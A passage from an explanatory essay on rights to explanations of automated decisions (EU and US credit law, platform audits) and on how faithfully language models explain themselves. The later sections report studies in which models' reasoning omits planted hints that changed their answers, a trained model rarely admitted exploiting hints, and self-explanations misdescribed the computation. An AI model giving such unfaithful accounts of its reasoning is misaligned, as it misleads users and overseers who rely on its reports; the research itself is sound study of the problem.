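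Ruth could find the error more directly by asking for her data. The GDPR gives people the right to get a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. If the copy shows two missed payments and she remembers one, she can challenge the refusal without understanding the score.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal their trade secrets. CDBF reports that this objection no longer justifies withholding the information from everyone. The company must give the information to the court or the data-protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. So a judge might examine a formula that the customer never sees. This is a sensible compromise for a complicated model, because the judge can ask an expert to explain it.

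The right covers only decisions made by automated means. If a loan officer seriously considers Ruth's case and merely consults the score, the bank can argue that a person made the decision. The Court had already narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But a refused applicant would find it difficult to prove how heavily the lender relied on the score.

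### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adopted in 2024, covers more of the cases in which a person makes the final decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

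This wording is closer to the institutional explanations that Theunissen and Browning recommend than to a feature attribution. A bank might explain that the score decides which applications a loan officer reviews, that the officer can overrule the score, and that the officer did not do so in Ruth's case. Ruth could use that to ask for a proper review. The article does not mention how different data would have changed the result, though courts may adopt the idea from the Dun & Bradstreet judgment when they decide what counts as meaningful.

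Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Under the Act as adopted, the article was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal covered the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not the one that contains Article 86. A postponement on those terms would give people a right to explanations before the definition it depends on takes effect, so it would be open to dispute whether they could use the right yet.

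### Notices of credit refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation. A lender can state the principal reasons in its notice of refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. *Towards algorithm auditing* notes that companies usually comply by listing no more than four reasons.

The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the regulation's explicit terms, a lender cannot satisfy it with the placebic explanation that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

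Ruth's notice could list missed payments, income, debt and time in her job. Those four reasons would cover her lender's whole formula, but a lender with a larger model has to choose which reasons to list. Shanklin and colleagues showed how a standard way of choosing can leave out the problem most worth fixing. The official commentary on the regulation also lets the lender name a factor without describing how it counted against her, so the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

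So Ruth may not learn from the notice that the lender counted two missed payments. The notice is useful partly because of another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. When a lender refuses an applicant because of information in a credit report, it must say which agency supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute anything inaccurate. Ruth knows from the words "missed payments" where to look in her report, and she can see the stranger's debt there.

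| | EU data-protection law | Article 86 of the EU AI Act | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Automated decisions with significant effects | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | Any refusal of credit |
| What the person can learn | How the system used her data, and how other data might have changed the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons, usually four at most |
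| How Ruth could find the error | By asking for a copy of her data | By asking the bank to explain its decision, if it mentions the two missed payments | By following the reason to her credit report |

### Whether people can contest the decision

For a factual mistake like the one in Ruth's record, the American arrangement is probably the most practical. The lender has to give its reasons without being asked, which helps because she may not know she has a right to them. The notice also directs her to a record she can check and an agency that has to investigate her dispute. The arrangement is much less useful to someone who accepts that her data is right but thinks the formula is unfair, because a list of four factors doesn't show how much each one counted or whether the lender should have used it.

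The European right goes further on paper. A person who learns how different data would have changed the result can question how much weight the company gave a factor, not just whether the data was accurate. But the customer in Vienna went through several rounds of proceedings over a phone contract worth €10 a month. Most applicants would try another phone company instead. The judgment should make the process easier for the next person, because a company that ignores a request now knows how a court is likely to respond.

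None of this shows how often explanations lead to a changed decision. To find out, researchers would have to follow refused applicants and count how many received a reason, understood it, complained and succeeded. A low success rate would be hard to interpret, because most refusals may be correct under the lender's rules. A better measure might be the share of known errors that applicants get corrected. An auditor could estimate this by comparing a sample of credit files with the original payment records.

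The advertising explanations are less useful. A user can learn from them that an advertiser wanted to reach people with her interests, but she has no decision to reverse and nobody to appeal to. She can remove the interest from her profile if it appears there. If it doesn't, a vague or false explanation leaves her guessing what to change.

### What auditors can see that users cannot

Researchers found the faults in these platform explanations because they had information that no ordinary user has. Andreou and colleagues knew which attributes the advertiser had chosen because they were the advertiser. Mousavi and colleagues knew that an account had never commented. Kaplan and colleagues could compare accounts that had identical histories up to a chosen moment, while a user has only one history.

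Auditors can also compare the explanations that different people receive for the same ad, which a user cannot do from her own screen. In Andreou and colleagues' campaigns, two people received different reasons for the same ad only when they had different attributes, so Facebook appeared to be treating people consistently.

Auditors can prove an explanation false without finding the true one, as with TikTok's comments, and their results can go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* tried to reproduce earlier sock-puppet studies but had difficulty because the platform and its content had changed and the original research had problems. Its own experiments suggest that the findings of a one-off audit often hold only briefly. A regulator would need to repeat the test regularly to know whether TikTok's explanations are accurate, and a platform that fixes a fault after an audit could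 reintroduce it in a later update.

Auditing a lender this way is harder. Anyone can buy an ad or open a TikTok account, but a researcher who applies for loans under invented identities may be committing fraud, and each real applicant has only one financial history. An auditor therefore needs the lender's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. With that access, she could quickly check whether the reasons in the refusal letters match how the system decides.

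## Explanations written by language models

Ruth's lender could use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write its refusal letters. Many users now get explanations as fluent text written by these models. Such text can be one of three things.

- **Visible reasoning.** Suppose the lender lets the language model decide on applications. Before it refuses Ruth, the model writes out some steps: two missed payments, a below-average income, therefore a high risk. Researchers call this a chain of thought.
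- **Self-explanation.** Ruth asks why the model refused her, and it writes an answer after the fact.
- **A description of another system's explanation.** The lender keeps its four-input formula, computes an attribution, and uses the language model only to turn the numbers into a paragraph.

In the first two cases, the model is writing about itself, so people readily assume that it has inside knowledge. But the chain of thought about Ruth's refusal could read the same if her postcode had been the real reason. Users may also not know which kind of text they are reading. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show people what seems to be a summary of a model's reasoning, not the reasoning itself.

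### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a language model's answer, so they create one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint in the question that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the accompanying text mentions the hint.

If 200 answers switch and 50 of the texts mention the hint, the score is 25%. The other 150 give some other justification for an answer the model did not choose without the hint.

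Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter, as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in the models' explanations, which gave reasons for the wrong answer instead.

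Those models came before reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The texts that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't use length to judge whether an explanation is complete. Anthropic's researchers also studied training that led a model to exploit hints more often, and the model's reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

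Young tested the same six types of hint on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of reasoning texts that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures of 2025 don't apply to reasoning models in general. Model family and training method predicted this share better than model size did.

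The figures also depend on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study but 59% in another study that Barez and colleagues cite. Three ways of classifying Young's 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

In Young's study, a keyword count found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

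### Why visible reasoning is not yet an explanation

Barez and colleagues first argued in July 2025 that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. The November 2026 version of their paper sets out four conditions that a faithful chain of thought has to meet. In their running example, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is therefore 30 cm.

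- **Each step makes a difference.** Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144. The model still answered 12, so the step had done little.
- **The answer depends on the reasoning.** Suppose the question contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model answers 32 without mentioning it. The steps about the third side are then not the reason for the answer.
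- **The text includes every important cause.** It need not describe every computation, but it can't omit one that decided the result.
- **The steps are sound.** Models sometimes write that the third side is 16 cm and then use 13 cm in the sum. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

The fourth condition, soundness, fits badly with the others. If a model reasons poorly, a faithful account should show that. Barez and colleagues concede this and say soundness is not a strict requirement, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

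The mismatch between a language model's written reasoning and its computation may arise partly because the model can process a problem along several routes at once, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its internal activity found that it combined ordinary calculation with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. This was a self-explanation rather than a chain of thought, and it was plausible but did not match the activity the researchers had traced.

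Many researchers nevertheless rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used them. In 217 of these papers, the method or a safety claim depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. Barez and colleagues still consider the reasoning useful for communication and for monitoring models, and they do not want developers to hide it. They want anyone who presents it as an explanation to test it and publish the result.

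### What a missing hint proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a direct reply to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because it may only be incomplete, as a summary is. This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", and Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem. But if a user asks why the model chose C and not B, and the hint made the difference, a text that omits the hint leaves out what the user asked about.

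A second difficulty is that language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so an answer that changes after a hint may have changed by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore advises against treating a single run as definitive evidence. It also notes that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers worse, in which case the request changes the behaviour being explained.

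The test may also stop working as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that leading models are misled by planted hints less and less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Even a model that scored perfectly by mentioning every planted hint could misdescribe everything else, including what influenced its answers when no hint was planted.

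Developers can train models to mention hints. *CRoS* (2026) compares one such method with earlier training. In one example, the question came with a block of data that gave a wrong answer and labelled it as peer-reviewed. Both models switched to the wrong answer, but only the CRoS model's text mentioned the hint, which would have given a user a reason to doubt the answer.

If models come to solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning, there will also be less text to test in the first place.

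### What people conclude from reasoning text

Palod and colleagues tested whether such text helps people notice wrong answers. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They had studied these subjects but could seldom solve the problems themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

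| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the text helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

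Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments make people accept an AI's answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this only weakly for one-sided arguments and not at all for full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Arguments for and against look like the best option for catching errors, but a drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance, because each percentage in the two middle columns comes from about 100 judgments.

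The last column is more troubling. Participants found the arguments the most helpful for understanding how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answers, and R1's own full reasoning the least helpful. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they were not a record of R1's reasoning.

In the user studies in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated raw reasoning from DeepSeek R1 as harder to interpret than summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, or reasoning that the researchers had verified as correct. The raw reasoning also took them more mental effort to read. They may simply have preferred tidier writing.

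Confused reasoning can be useful, though. When participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Confused reasoning accompanied wrong answers more often, and participants seem to have taken it as a warning. A product that replaces the raw text with a smooth summary might remove that warning, but this experiment was too small to show whether it does.

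### Predicting a model's other answers

A self-explanation could misdescribe a model's computation and still help people predict what the model will do. Mayne and colleagues tested this with a version of forward simulation in which the model wrote the explanation. For example, if a model answers that a patient has heart disease and gives his age as the reason, a reader should expect a different answer for a much younger but otherwise identical patient.

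The researchers compared how often a predictor was right with and without the explanation, and divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of related questions, mostly about health, work and money, the gain ranged from 11% to about 37%. So each model's explanations contained some useful information about how that model would answer other questions.

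Most of that information required no inside knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and in the other four families it fell even less. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from something another capable model could supply, such as a sensible account of what usually matters in such cases. The remaining tenth suggests that models have some access to facts about themselves that outsiders lack.

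The researchers list figures for ten models. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who relied on its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

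The predictors in this study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people. The participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

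People became much more confident, but their accuracy rose by only two percentage points, which is well within the range of chance for about 700 predictions in each condition. Language models that did the same task gained far more from the explanations, about 15 percentage points for the stronger of two and about 30 for the weaker. On the questions that people had answered, a language model made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Results like Mayne and colleagues' are therefore a poor guide to what human readers learn.

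How much an explanation helps probably also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended earlier work on yes-or-no questions to longer outputs. Explanations made it easier to predict a model's news summaries, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. The researchers suspect that judging explanations by whether they help predict outputs works better for tasks that depend on skill than for those that depend on knowledge.

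### When a language model describes a chart

A language model that only describes another system's explanation does not have to report on its own workings, but its description can still be wrong in two ways. The original explanation may misrepresent the system, and the model's text may misrepresent the explanation. A language model that turned Ruth's attribution into a letter could easily write that each missed payment lowered her score by 7.5 points. Readers tend to make this mistake themselves, and in a letter from the bank it would look like a fact.

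*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested how people respond to such descriptions. In August 2026, 128 people looked at seven explanations of AI predictions, including two heatmaps and several charts from methods such as SHAP and LIME. They saw each explanation alone and beside a text by GPT-5.6 Sol that described how to read the picture and what it meant in that case. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

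Average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both gains were highly significant, and perceived understanding rose for all seven pictures. People who had used XAI tools less often gained more. An earlier run with 63 other people and texts from the older GPT-4o gave similar results.

This is good evidence that people like having the text, but it shows very little about what they understood, because nobody had to answer a question about the charts, predict an output or find a mistake. In Chromik and colleagues' experiment, people rated their own understanding lower once they saw how they had done on a test. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their result could reflect either a real improvement in understanding or an illusion of it, and recommend that future studies include comprehension checks and error-detection tasks.

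The details give some reason to suspect that this sense of understanding is an illusion. The largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points, was for a heatmap of a single circuit board with a suspected defect. The heatmap shows where the model found something unusual, which gives people little basis for agreeing that "I understand how the model works". People also spent only about 5% longer on the pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the text, or read it instead of studying the chart.

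A simpler possible cause of the rise in trust is that the researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about the circuit board therefore included a finding from an earlier study that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. A reader could reasonably trust the prediction more after learning this, without understanding the heatmap any better. A fairer test would leave out such figures and include some wrong predictions to see whether people trusted those more as well.

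### Letting users ask questions

Language models can still answer users in plain words and take follow-up questions, which charts and form letters cannot do. The answers need not be the language model's guesses. Truss and colleagues describe TalkToModel, a system that lets people question a machine-learning model in conversation and works from the model and its data. They cite evidence that such conversational systems improve performance on objective tasks as well as people's opinions. The Explanation Navigator likewise uses standard XAI methods for the computation.

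Suppose Ruth asks, "What if I had missed only one payment?" A language model that has seen only her attribution might again count 7.5 points per missed payment and tell her that she would still have been refused. A system that passes her question to the lender's formula would tell her that she would have received the loan. Both replies could be equally polite and clear. If she then asks which two payments she missed, the second system could look them up, and she would see the stranger's debt.

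The user has to think of the question first, which Truss and colleagues see as a weakness of conversational systems. The system also has to interpret her words correctly, so showing her the exact change it tested would help.

Developers can check explanations of a language model's behaviour by changing the input and running the model again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this process. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had misread a short piece of computer code that picks a random number, stating the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The code called its two settings "max" and "min", although the number it picked could be higher than "max". When the automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses, which is strong evidence that the names had caused the error.

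An investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2, and running the model 30 times deals with the variation in its answers. The investigation doesn't reveal the model's internal computation, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that its written explanations may be partly wrong, so they rely on the measured changes instead. The same method would work on a lender's language model that told Ruth her postcode had played no part in the refusal. An auditor could change only the postcode in her application and count the refusals in 30 new decisions.
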